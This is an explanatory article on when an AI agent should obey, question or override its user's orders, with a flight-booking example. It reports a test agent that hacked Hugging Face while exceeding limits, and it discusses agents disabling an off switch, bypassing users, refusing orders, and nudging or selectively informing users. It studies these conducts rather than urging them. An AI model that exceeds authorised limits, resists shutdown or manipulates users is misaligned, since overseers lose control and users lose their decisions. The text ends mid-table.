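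They also prove that the best agent always obeys if and only if its user is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational user orders B over A only if an hour is worth more than 20 euros. That order lets the agent rule out every lower figure, and since B is the better flight at all the remaining figures, it is also better at their average. But if the user sometimes errs, the agent will eventually know the weights well enough to recognise mistaken orders, and it can do better by not following them.

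A designer who makes an agent always obey therefore gives up some value. The theorem doesn't show that disobedience is worthwhile for a real agent, because the gain of 8 euros a trip depends on the agent having the right model of the user.

### The benefit of the doubt

The best agent can disobey even the first order it receives. Suppose market research shows that 90% of travellers value an hour at 30 euros, and a new customer orders A. The order lowers the probability that this customer values an hour at 30 euros from 0.9 to 0.77. That is still high enough for the agent to book B, even though the order is all it knows about this particular customer.

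A *maximum-likelihood* agent ignores the market research and adopts whichever utility makes the orders it has received most probable. An order for A is more probable if an hour is worth 10 euros, so the agent adopts that figure and books A. Milli and colleagues prove that when the human is noisily rational, such a robot obeys the first order whenever any set of weights would make that order the best option. The proof requires a limit on the size of the weights, since larger weights can always make the order slightly more probable. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient to a first order.

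If the market research is right, giving the new customer this benefit of the doubt is worse than booking B by 16 euros on average. The benefit of the doubt is also temporary. After two orders for B and one for A, the maximum-likelihood agent adopts 30 euros and books B, as the agent at the start of this section would.

Maximum likelihood also protects against a wrong noise scale if the agent can rescale all its weights. The agent that used the market research lacks this protection. If it had assumed a noise scale of 10 euros instead of 30, the same order would have reduced the probability of 30 euros to 0.31, and the agent would have booked A.

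### Missing features

Being wrong about which features matter to the user is a more serious problem for an agent. Milli and colleagues simulated maximum-likelihood robots choosing among ten actions for humans who cared about ten features. Robots with too few features disobeyed more than they should have, and some left the human worse off than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct list, but they still outperformed blind obedience, eventually by the largest possible margin.

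More features give the agent more ways to explain an order as a good choice. Flight F costs 150 euros and takes seven hours, which makes it more expensive and slower than A. If the agent knows only about price and duration and assumes the user wants both to be low, F is worse than A however much the user values an hour, and the agent will never book it, no matter how often the user orders it. With a feature for the departure airport, the agent could infer that the user wants to leave from the airport near home. Designers should therefore include a feature if they are unsure whether it matters.

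The agent can also test whether it lacks a feature:

1. It carries out every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations.
2. For each of these orders, it finds the maximum-likelihood weights from that order alone, and checks whether it would have obeyed the order using those weights.
3. If nearly all the orders pass, it starts to act on its estimate. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

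The test works because a maximum-likelihood robot obeys any first order that some set of weights can explain. If a user orders flights like F, which no weights can explain, on three trips out of ten, only 70% of the orders pass, and the agent should conclude that it is missing something. In the simulations, robots that used the test outperformed the others when features were missing and did equally well when none were.

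The test can't detect every missing feature. A user who orders A because it leaves from a nearby airport passes, since the order also fits a user who values an hour at less than 20 euros. The two orders for B and the one for A would all pass. Even after a successful test, the agent has to allow for the user having a reason that its model leaves out.

### A reason the agent does not know about

Suppose that when the user orders A, there is a 0.2 probability that they have a reason missing from the agent's model, such as a colleague on the same flight, and that this reason is worth 100 euros to them. This adds an expected 0.2 × 100 = 20 euros to the value of A. The agent expected to gain only 14 euros by overriding the order, so it should obey.

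(That calculation slightly overstates the case. If the user does have such a reason, the order for A says little about what an hour is worth, so the agent should keep more of its earlier confidence in 30 euros. With this correction, obeying is better by about 4 euros instead of 6.)

The agent needn't have thought such a reason likely beforehand. A user with a reason worth 100 euros would order A about 92% of the time, and one without it 32% of the time. If the agent gave the reason a probability of 8% before the order, it should therefore give it 20% afterwards. The orders the agent might override are the ones that surprise it, and hidden reasons are more common among these than among orders in general.

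The 8% figure can't come from the agent's model of price and duration. A designer could estimate it by having the agent ask users about surprising orders for a while and counting how many give a reason that the model doesn't include.

### When asking beats acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the choice between acting and asking. A robot is considering an action without knowing its value to the human. It can act immediately, which in the game includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

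Suppose the flight agent finds a non-refundable fare. Compared with doing nothing, buying it would leave the user 40 euros better off with probability 0.6 and 50 euros worse off with probability 0.4.

| What the agent does | Average gain to the user, in euros |
|---|---|
| Buys the fare without asking | 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks a user who always answers correctly | 0.6 × 40 = 24 |
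| Asks a user who answers wrongly 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 50 = 15.2 |
| Asks a user who answers at random | 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 50 = 2 |

If the user answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 24 − 44e euros. Acting without asking is worth 4 euros, so asking is better when e is below about 0.45. The user doesn't have to be very reliable for a question to be worthwhile, if answering costs nothing.

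Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting or doing nothing, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is very confident that the action is good, because a rational human will approve it if it is. But if the robot is completely certain, it learns nothing by asking. If the agent had been sure that the fare was worth exactly 4 euros, asking the user who errs 20% of the time would have reduced the average gain from 4 euros to 3.2.

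For a robot whose beliefs about the action's worth follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for how much better it is to ask than to take the best alternative:

gain from asking = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average increase in the probability of approval for each extra unit of the action's worth. If the human's answers were unrelated to the action's worth, s would be zero and the robot could only lose by asking. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would press an off switch for reasons unrelated to the driving.

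A designer who tries to make an agent safer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants risks making it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the added uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait for approval, but beyond a certain point the robot could no longer tell which action was worth proposing. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

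The game treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide by itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reformulates the problem so that the human has information the robot lacks, and criticises an earlier version in which the robot didn't learn the human's preferences.

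The same reasoning applies to the order for A. Given a 0.2 probability that the user has a hidden reason to prefer A, overriding the order is worth about 4 euros less than obeying it. Asking a reliable user is worth about 17.5 euros more than obeying, because the user will switch to B if an hour is worth 30 euros to them and they have no other reason to prefer A. The agent doesn't need to know the reason, since the user can take it into account when answering.

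However, this assumes the user won't repeat the original mistake. A user who ordered A because they thought B also took six hours will say yes if the agent asks only "Are you sure?" The agent should instead say that A takes six hours and B takes three but costs 60 euros more, and ask which one to book.

### When the agent knows something the user does not

The wording of the question matters even if the user is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that is helping a user delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of the operating system. The assistant knows which version its deletion code works on. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

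| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks "Shall I run the code?" without mentioning the version. A user with the old system should refuse, since the code is worth −1 to them on average, and a user with the new system should agree, since it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant instead runs the code for the old version without asking and asks only about the code for the new one, even though the assistant then sometimes runs code that doesn't work on the user's computer.

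The best assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user who shares all its goals, which never happens in the original off-switch game. It does so only because its question leaves out what it knows. If it told the user which version the code was for, the user would agree only when the code matched the computer, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer to a rational user without loss.

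Giving the user only a little more information can have the opposite effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, an assistant whose user knows only the first digit of the version number should always ask. If the user knows the full number, the assistant should run one of the two kinds of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the user makes fewer decisions. Garber and colleagues also consider users who infer nothing from being asked. Such users can do worse with more information, which could give an assistant a reason to keep them uninformed.

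So a designer can't assume that an agent with the right goal will keep its user informed and in charge. It is safer to require the agent to include the facts its recommendation depends on in every question it asks. For the flight agent, these are the prices, the durations, and any other feature that changed its estimate.

Garber and colleagues assume that answering questions places no burden on the user. In practice, questions take up the user's attention, and frequent ones can make the answers worse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. If the user in the non-refundable fare example approves every request, the agent gains 4 euros on average, the same as it would without asking. An agent should therefore save its questions for decisions where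 a good answer is worth a lot.

### Whether the user should have the last word

The best argument for departing from an order is that the order can be a slip. If someone reaches for B but accidentally taps A, which takes six hours of travel, an agent that books B is doing what they decided. The user may also be unable to judge. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual mode. Obeying in such cases serves neither the user's utility nor their autonomy. The theorem on autonomy advantage implies that the potential gain from departing from orders is largest for the people who err most.

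The first reason to follow orders is that the agent may be wrong. The theorem guarantees a gain only if the agent has the right model, and the agent can't use that model to detect what it leaves out. A mistaken agent may also be confident, so requiring high confidence before it overrides an order is only partial protection. The user's order is often the only sign the agent will get that its model is missing a feature, and it loses that information if it dismisses the order as noise.

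The argument from autonomy applies even when the agent is right. Suppose flight B really is better for the user by 14 euros. It is still the user's money and journey, and many people would be angry to find that their assistant had booked a different flight. A designer can include some of this in the calculation, so that if the user would pay 15 euros to avoid being overruled, the agent should obey. But this treats control as a feature to trade against the others, and someone who thinks adults have a right to make their own mistakes will not accept that the right disappears when the better flight is worth 16 euros more to the user.

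In this example, asking the user satisfies both arguments, because it catches the slip and leaves the decision with the user. The arguments conflict only when the agent can't ask, or when the user has heard the facts and still orders A. In the second case, the agent should book A. A slip or a misread timetable is now unlikely, which removes most of the case for overriding, and the user is more likely to have a reason the agent doesn't know about.

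If there is no time to ask the user, such as when a pilot is landing a spacecraft, the designer has to decide in advance which seemingly sub-optimal actions the agent should accept, for instance by setting the tolerance α in shared control.

### Grounds for refusing

When an order would harm other people, more is at stake than the user's preferences and autonomy. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine should be able to refuse orders, but should give the user a reason each time and let the user override some refusals. They propose that the machine check whether a request is feasible, safe, consistent with legal and ethical norms, and compatible with its other tasks. It would run these checks only when something about the request calls for them, because checking every order would be slow.

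| Why the machine refuses | Can the user override the refusal? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would interfere with more important tasks | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user would have to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the machine refused on legal or ethical grounds, the user would also have to argue the point with it.

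This is a position paper with no experiments, and its rules don't fit all of its examples. In one, a robot guide dog refuses to cross the road because a car is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues write that the owner should not be able to override this refusal, although their table allows users to override refusals that protect them. They also discuss a surgeon who accepts a risk that a medical robot would refuse. The surgeon understands the danger, but the blind owner can't see the car, so it would make more sense to base the right to override on whether the user has the information the machine is acting on.

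Another example is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. This counts as an ethical refusal, so according to the table, the user could override it by accepting liability. But Slavkovik and colleagues protect bystanders because they have not consented to the risk, and neither have the people who would receive the emails.

Nothing on this list gives the agent grounds to refuse the order for flight A. The order is possible, safe and legal, and only looks like a poor choice. The closest example in the paper is a household robot that refuses to bring an alcoholic a beer, also for the user's own good. Slavkovik and colleagues place this among the refusals that would be more acceptable for a user to reject.

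### The rules that AI companies publish

OpenAI's rules also distinguish between objecting to an instruction and overriding it. The 2025 Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Within the limits set by the first two, the model should follow the user's instructions. It may "politely push back" on a request that seems to go against the user's interests, while "remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences.

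The same version requires the model and the user to agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the model may do, how much it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, an assistant arranging a business trip to London lists its assumptions, including a preference for non-stop flights, and proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours before booking anything. It must then stay within the agreed scope even when going beyond it looks better for the user, and must ask for a wider scope if that would produce a much better result.

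OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want its models to decide for themselves which instructions to follow. If OpenAI trained them to judge this by its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. The company therefore treats benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one for the model to pursue independently. This argument is about who should hold power, so it would apply even if the model's judgement were excellent. It is less persuasive for a private choice such as which flight to book, where the model would be applying the user's own values, but the risk of estimating those values wrongly supports the same rule.

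OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company's approach in the updated document is based on fidelity to human intent, which does not mean literal obedience. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. A flight agent following this rule could recommend B based on past bookings, but it would have to say that it was assuming an hour was worth 30 euros.

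In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi finds the order of authority essentially unchanged from an earlier version. Under the new version, the model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. This is close to the earlier suggestion that a booking agent should aim for the preferences its user would have on reflection, except that here the user decides whether the agent has guessed them correctly. The rule on limiting side effects has moved from the highest level of authority to the user's level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside.

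thezvi describes the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models as emphasising character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action. A model with good character might well treat the order for A the same way as one that follows a rule about final decisions. The difference matters more in situations that no rule covers, where a model trained on character has to judge for itself how far to defer.

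OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the new version, so a designer who builds an agent on one of them still has to test how it responds to orders that look wrong.

### Doing more than the user authorised

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI revised its guidelines following growing scrutiny of AI alignment, after it disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. CNA describes the case as an example of how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing their assigned goals.

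This case is weak evidence of how often a booking agent would be right to book B, because the agent was not overruling a user for the user's own good. It does show that an agent has to obey limits as well as pursue goals, since it can work hard at its task and still do great harm by ignoring restrictions on how to do it. An agent that weighed each restriction against its estimate of the user's utility would ignore the restriction whenever the estimate was wrong by enough, which is when the restriction is most useful. A designer should therefore enforce the limits outside the agent's calculation, for example with a payment card that declines any purchase above the agreed budget.

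The limits also affect how the agent may depart from an order. If it delays booking A to ask a question, the user loses a little time, and perhaps the fare. If it books B instead, it spends 60 euros without the user's agreement, possibly on a nonrefundable ticket. The agent therefore needs much less evidence to pause than to substitute its own choice. By default, it should carry out the order or ask about it, but refuse if the order would seriously harm someone else.

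Users can change this default if they want more help. A traveller who often books in a hurry might tell the agent to switch to the faster flight whenever it costs less than 70 euros more and saves at least three hours, and to send a message afterwards. If the traveller then orders A, the agent may book B, because the traveller has already authorised the switch.

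## Choosing a costlier plan that the user expects or will carry out

An agent can know what its user wants and still cause trouble by pursuing it in an unexpected way. Suppose a traveller asks for a return trip, and the agent saves 20 euros by buying two single tickets from different airlines. The traveller sees two charges from unfamiliar companies, suspects fraud and blocks the card. An ordinary return ticket would have been better despite the extra cost. An agent that only gives advice has a similar problem, because its plan may depend on steps the user won't take.

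### Matching what the user expects

The agent plans with its own model of the task, which covers the state of the world, the goal and what the agent can do. The user has beliefs about the same things, some of which may be false, and expects the plan that would be best if those beliefs were true. (Unlike in expectation mismatch, the user has stated the right goal, and only the plan is a surprise.) *Explicable planning* weighs the cost of a plan against its distance from the expected one. The agent picks the plan with the lowest value of

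cost + λ × distance from the expected plan,

where λ is the extra cost it will accept to bring the plan one unit closer to what the user expects.

Suppose a search robot can reach a room in 10 minutes through five corridors that its supervisor doesn't expect it to use, or in 14 minutes by the expected route. The fast route scores 10 + 5λ and the expected one 14, so the expected route has the lower, better score once λ exceeds 0.8. A third route that takes 11.5 minutes and uses two unexpected corridors would score better than both for any λ between 0.5 and 1.25.

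A designer can estimate λ from how much time surprises take up. If the supervisor halts the robot for a minute at each unexpected corridor to check for problems, λ is 1 and the third route is best, with a total of 13.5 minutes. The right λ also depends on how the designer measures distance. The agent could measure how much worse the plan looks to the user than the best plan they know of, instead of counting corridors. If the supervisor thinks rubble would make the fast route take 25 minutes, its distance is 11, and the expected route wins once λ exceeds 0.36.

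### Explaining the better plan

The robot could also take the fast route and tell the supervisor why. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's beliefs about the task. It is complete when the robot's plan is the best one according to the corrected beliefs. Their method chooses the plan and the explanation together, by minimising

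number of facts in the explanation + w × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's cheapest plan).

At w = 0, the robot picks whichever plan needs the least explaining. If w is large enough, it picks its lowest-cost plan and the shortest explanation that makes sense of it. Values in between can produce a *balanced plan*, which costs a little more than the lowest-cost plan but takes fewer facts to explain.

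In their demonstration, a robot has to photograph something in a damaged building, and its commander has a map from before the disaster. The commander expects the robot to take a route that is now blocked, so the robot has to explain something whichever way it goes. It can report only the blockage, then clear some rubble and follow a route close to the expected one. Or it can report the blockage and two new openings, then go through collapsed walls without having to clear rubble.

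The search for the best combination can be slow. In versions of two standard planning problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the robot and the user disagreed about two facts, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they disagreed about ten. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) presents a faster method that treats explaining as an action in the plan. The planner keeps track of what the user believes, and it allows an action only if the robot can do it and the user believes that it can. Ordinary planning software can then solve the whole problem. Some actions also make a separate explanation unnecessary. For example, a robot that lifts a heavy box in front of the user doesn't need to announce that it can.

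### How people responded

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested these ideas with people in two studies based on the damaged building. In the first, participants played the robot and explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's faulty map. Twelve people had to show that each route was possible and the best available, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Ten others had to do the same with as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the minimal explanations the algorithm would have chosen. Participants in both groups were more confident that corrections to the map were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added their own notes, such as a comparison with the route the teammate might have expected.

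In the second study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a proposed route and had to say whether it was the best route or merely a possible one. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. People who asked for an explanation usually went on to judge the route correctly. Participants asked much less often when the route was the best on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which deducted more points for mistakes than for questions, and partly to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. Balanced routes prompted about as many requests as the robot's optimal routes, because both looked wrong until the robot explained them.

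The averages show what the robot gave up to avoid explaining:

| Route | Cost to the robot | Facts to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the commander's map | 16 | None |

If these figures described a single map, the robot should take its lowest-cost route when telling the commander a fact costs less than 2 units, the balanced route when it costs between 2 and 7.5 units, and the expected route when it costs more. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the thresholds are only illustrative. But they suggest that conforming to a false belief can cost much more than correcting it with a short explanation.

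The study is less informative about trust. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but the study did not compare them with a group that received no explanations. The route counts are also puzzling, because 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324 routes, but the results cover 382 routes that needed an explanation, 25 balanced routes and 40 expected ones.

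### Learning what the user expects

These methods require the agent to know what the user believes about the world and about the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does, and that the user can plan as well as the robot. A real agent has to estimate the user's beliefs and planning ability, and it should also estimate how much each user minds being surprised. Participants in the second study fell into two groups, and one asked for explanations much more readily than the other, so a single λ would probably suit neither group.

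The user's expectations also change as they watch the agent. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a robot collecting four objects from a burning building. The user expects it to take the shortest path, but the robot is sensitive to heat and starts by going around a corridor near the fire. The user can infer that the robot avoids heat. Its lowest-cost plan would later take it through a short passage near the fire, which would now confuse the user, so it makes a second small detour. The resulting plan is slightly costlier than the lowest-cost one, but the robot no longer has to follow the path that the user expected at the start.

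The agent predicts this change with Bayes' rule. It lists the features of itself that the user may be wrong about (four yes-or-no features give 16 possible beliefs) and updates the probability of each belief after every action, assuming noisy rationality. It then scores a plan by how much the user would expect each action at the moment of seeing it, minus a weight times the plan's cost.

For example, suppose the user starts out 20% sure that the robot avoids heat. A robot that avoids heat would make the first detour 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would make it 10% of the time. The user should expect a detour with probability 0.26 before seeing one. After seeing it, they should be 69% sure that the robot avoids heat and expect the next detour with probability 0.65.

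In simulations with stacked blocks, the user's predicted belief moved gradually towards the truth over ten tasks, and more slowly when observations were noisy. This shows that the calculation works, but a real user might have been looking away or might have blamed the detour on a fault. Hanni and Zhang also ran a taxi-task study with people, and report that participants revised their expectations as they watched. An agent can check its prediction by occasionally asking the user what they think it will do next.

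### Advice that the user may not follow

When the user has to carry out the plan, the agent needs to know what they will actually do. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, by Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet, cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by nearly 6%. The paper makes a simple assumption about *adherence*, which is how often a user carries out the agent's recommendation:

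what the user does = h × the advice + (1 − h) × the user's habit.

In every situation, the user follows the agent's advice with probability h and otherwise follows their habit, doing what they would have done without the advice. The agent knows the habit and h, and h doesn't depend on what the agent recommends.

If there is only one decision to make, the agent should recommend the best option however rarely the user listens, because it can't affect the value of what the user does out of habit. This is no longer true when one step leads to another. Suppose a traveller who values an hour at 30 euros would normally book flight B, worth −250 to them. The agent can recommend connection D, which is worth −210 if they collect their bag and go straight to the second check-in desk. But they habitually stop for a meal at airports, which would make them miss the second flight and end up with −410.

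If the agent recommends D and then recommends going straight to the desk, the traveller follows each piece of advice with probability h. Compared with B, they gain 40 euros if they follow both and lose 160 if they follow only the first, so the average gain is

h × (40h − 160(1 − h)) = h × (200h − 160).

| Adherence h | Average gain from recommending D instead of B, in euros |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −32 |
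| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 |
| 1 | 40 |

A traveller who follows only some of the advice can end up in a situation where their own habit causes problems. For example, stopping for a meal does no harm if they have a direct flight, but it could make them miss a connection.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any h strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where recommending the ordinary best plan leaves the user worse off than no advice, by as much as we like. They avoid this by replacing each recommendation, in the agent's model, with the mixture of advice and habit that it would produce. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. The best advice in this new problem has several useful properties:

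- It never makes the user worse off on average than their habit, because the agent could always recommend the habit.
- It is the same as the ordinary best plan when h is close enough to 1.
- It stays the best even if the user chooses when to ignore the agent in the most damaging way, as long as they follow it with at least probability h each time.
- If the agent knows only a range for h, it can protect against the worst case by planning for the lowest value.

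The last rule is cautious. If the traveller's adherence is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the agent recommends B and gives up an average gain of 18 euros if adherence turns out to be 0.9.

The paper applies the method to two simulated problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out. In the other, a patient takes a low, medium or high dose of a drug. High doses are unpleasant but protect better against death. The ordinary best plan gives low doses in the two healthiest conditions and high doses in the rest.

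| Problem | User's habit | Lowest adherence at which the ordinary best plan is still the best advice | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Drug | Always low | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Drug | Always medium | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Drug | Always high | 0.20 | Almost none |

What users do when they ignore the advice matters as much as how often they follow it. A patient who habitually takes a high dose is safe when they ignore the advice, so the agent can recommend the ordinary best plan even if they rarely follow it. No real operators or patients took part, so these figures show how large the effect can be but not how common it is.

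A designer will seldom know h in advance. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) have the agent estimate it as the share of its recommendations that the user has followed. If that is 7 out of 10 and the user follows the next one, the estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.73. Meanwhile, the agent learns which advice works best. Faros et al. prove that it eventually finds the best advice, assuming that it already knows the user's habit and that the habit never varies. The agent also has to be careful about which bookings it counts, because if it recommends B to someone who always books B, the booking doesn't show whether they listened.

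### When adherence depends on the advice

People are more likely to follow some recommendations than others. For example, a doctor may accept a small change in dose but reject a large one. So the best decision may not be the best one to recommend, even when there is only one decision to make.

Suppose the best option is worth 100 to the user, who would follow a recommendation to choose it 30% of the time. The second-best option is worth 80, and the user would follow a recommendation to choose that one 90% of the time. If they reject the advice, they fall back on an option worth 40.

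| Recommendation | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Best option | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 |
| Second-best option | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 |

The agent should recommend the option with the highest value of

adherence to that option × (its value − the value of the fallback),

which is 18 for the best option and 36 for the second. If the fallback were worth 75, the figures would be 7.5 and 4.5, and the agent should recommend the best option after all. A user with a good fallback loses little by rejecting ambitious advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that their method also works when adherence varies in this way, so the agent can apply it to plans with many steps.

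The calculation needs a separate adherence figure for every option, including those the agent has never recommended to this user. These figures may also change if the agent gives the user a good reason to follow its recommendation. With the original fallback, the best option becomes the better recommendation once the user would follow it more than 60% of the time, and a good reason might be enough to reach that level. An agent that never recommends the best option will not learn whether the user would follow it.

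Warehouse workers at Alibaba, the Chinese retail company, often ignored a program that told them which size of box to use. The company changed the recommendation for orders where the workers were more likely than not to overrule it. According to the field study that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. In some cases the workers' choices had been better than the program's, because it did not account for goods that fold or compress.

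### Choosing a move that the partner can follow up

Sometimes the agent and the user each control part of a decision. In a chess variant called Hand and Brain, one partner names a type of piece and the other decides where to move it. Naming the queen is a mistake if the partner won't see the only good queen move.

Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, study a mathematical version of this. The agent and the user search for the highest point of an unknown landscape. In each round, the agent picks the east–west coordinate, the user then picks the north–south one, and both see the height at that point. Suppose the agent knows of a point 10 high, but the user would pick a different north–south coordinate and reach only 3. If another east–west coordinate has a best height of 8 and the user would reach 7 there, the agent should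 choose that one.

To predict the user's choice, the agent models what the user believes about the landscape, how far they revise those beliefs after each round, and how much they like to explore uncertain places. It estimates the last two from the user's choices, simulates how the search might continue, and picks the coordinate with the best expected result. In case the user model is poor, the objective also rewards coordinates that look promising by the agent's own beliefs.

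The experiment ran for 20 rounds with simulated users on landscapes with three peaks. The score is the greatest height found, out of 100. The greedy agent picks the coordinate of the point that looks best to it and ignores what the user will do.

| Simulated user | Agent with a user model | Greedy agent | Agent choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises beliefs readily, explores little | 77.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
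| Revises beliefs slowly, explores little | 76.2 | 69.4 | 64.2 |
| Revises beliefs readily, explores a lot | 79.3 | 69.5 | 62.0 |
| Revises beliefs slowly, explores a lot | 73.5 | 67.5 | 58.7 |

An optimiser that controlled both coordinates scored 88.9, so the agent with a user model closed roughly a third of the gap between the greedy agent and this optimiser. The results varied a lot, with standard deviations of more than 20 points. The greedy agent was ahead in the early rounds, and did slightly better overall (72.1 against 69.5) when neither partner knew anything about the landscape at the start.

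When Khoshvishkaie and colleagues removed the credit for the agent's own beliefs, scores rose by 1 or 2 points with users who explored little and fell by 4 to 7 points with users who explored a lot. It seems an agent can rely more on its user model when the user is predictable. The simulated users fit the model's assumptions. The agent took about a minute to choose each move, which is too slow for most work with real people.

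### Whether this amounts to managing the user

In all these methods, the agent chooses what to do or say partly by predicting the user's reaction, as a manipulator does. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* warns that an agent that can model what people believe can use that ability to deceive them, and that people may not realise a seemingly simple tool is modelling them.

Even an agent with good intentions can entrench a false belief. If the search robot always takes the 14-minute route, its supervisor will never learn that the shorter one is open, and may send a colleague on the longer route too. A user who hears only about the option worth 80 will reasonably conclude that the agent knows of nothing better. The user then loses the chance to choose the best option, while the agent's records show that the user is satisfied and nearly always follows its advice.

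The best reply is that the agent should explain first when explaining is easy, and conform to a false belief only when it isn't. Taking the expected route adds 4 minutes to every trip, but the supervisor needs to hear about the open corridor only once. If the explanation is as much of a burden as a 6-minute delay, the time saved outweighs it by the second trip. Similarly, one sentence sent before the charges appeared would have kept the traveller from blocking the card. The robot may still have good reason to take the expected route and explain afterwards when the radio link is poor or the supervisor is handling an emergency.

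The same reply works for advice. The agent can say which option it considers best, then offer the second as one the user may find easier. If 30% of users then took the best option, 60% the second and 10% the fallback, the expected value would be 82, compared with 76 when the agent mentions only the second. Real users might respond less well, for example by putting off the decision, but the agent can measure this.

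A true explanation can still be selective. The method of Chakraborti and colleagues can only correct the user's beliefs towards the agent's own model, so the agent can't use it to invent a blocked corridor. But the method looks for the fewest facts that make the agent's plan appear best, and leaves the user's other mistakes uncorrected. Correcting one of those mistakes later can make the earlier plan look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe a longer explanation that stays valid whatever the user learns afterwards, which would suit an agent that works with the same person for months.

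Explaining also protects the user when the agent is wrong. In the adherence model, more adherence is always better if the agent adjusts its advice, but this assumes that the agent is maximising the right objective. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give another example in which the advice and the user's habit are both flawed, and the user does best by following the advice only some of the time. Rewarding the agent for adherence itself would push users away from this partial adherence. If the agent gives its reasons, the user can reject the advice when they have information that the agent lacks, as the warehouse workers did.

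## Testing whether the agent serves the user

An agent's own score can't show whether the user is better off, because the agent calculates it from the objective that may be wrong. A designer needs other evidence, and four measurements provide most of it:

- the loss in the user's utility compared with the best available action;
- how well the agent predicts *held-out choices*, which are choices by the user that it did not learn from;
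- obedience, counted separately for orders that are right for the user and orders that are mistaken;
- the user's later judgement, once they have lived with the result and know what else they could have had.

The loss in utility matters most, but a tester can calculate it only when the user's utility is already known, as with a simulated user. Suppose a simulated user values an hour at 30 euros and chooses on every trip between flight A (100 euros, 6 hours) and flight B (160 euros, 3 hours). The user orders B, the better flight, 73% of the time. In the specified reward, an hour is worth only 10 euros.

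| Agent | Average specified reward | Average loss in utility | Right orders followed | Mistaken orders followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
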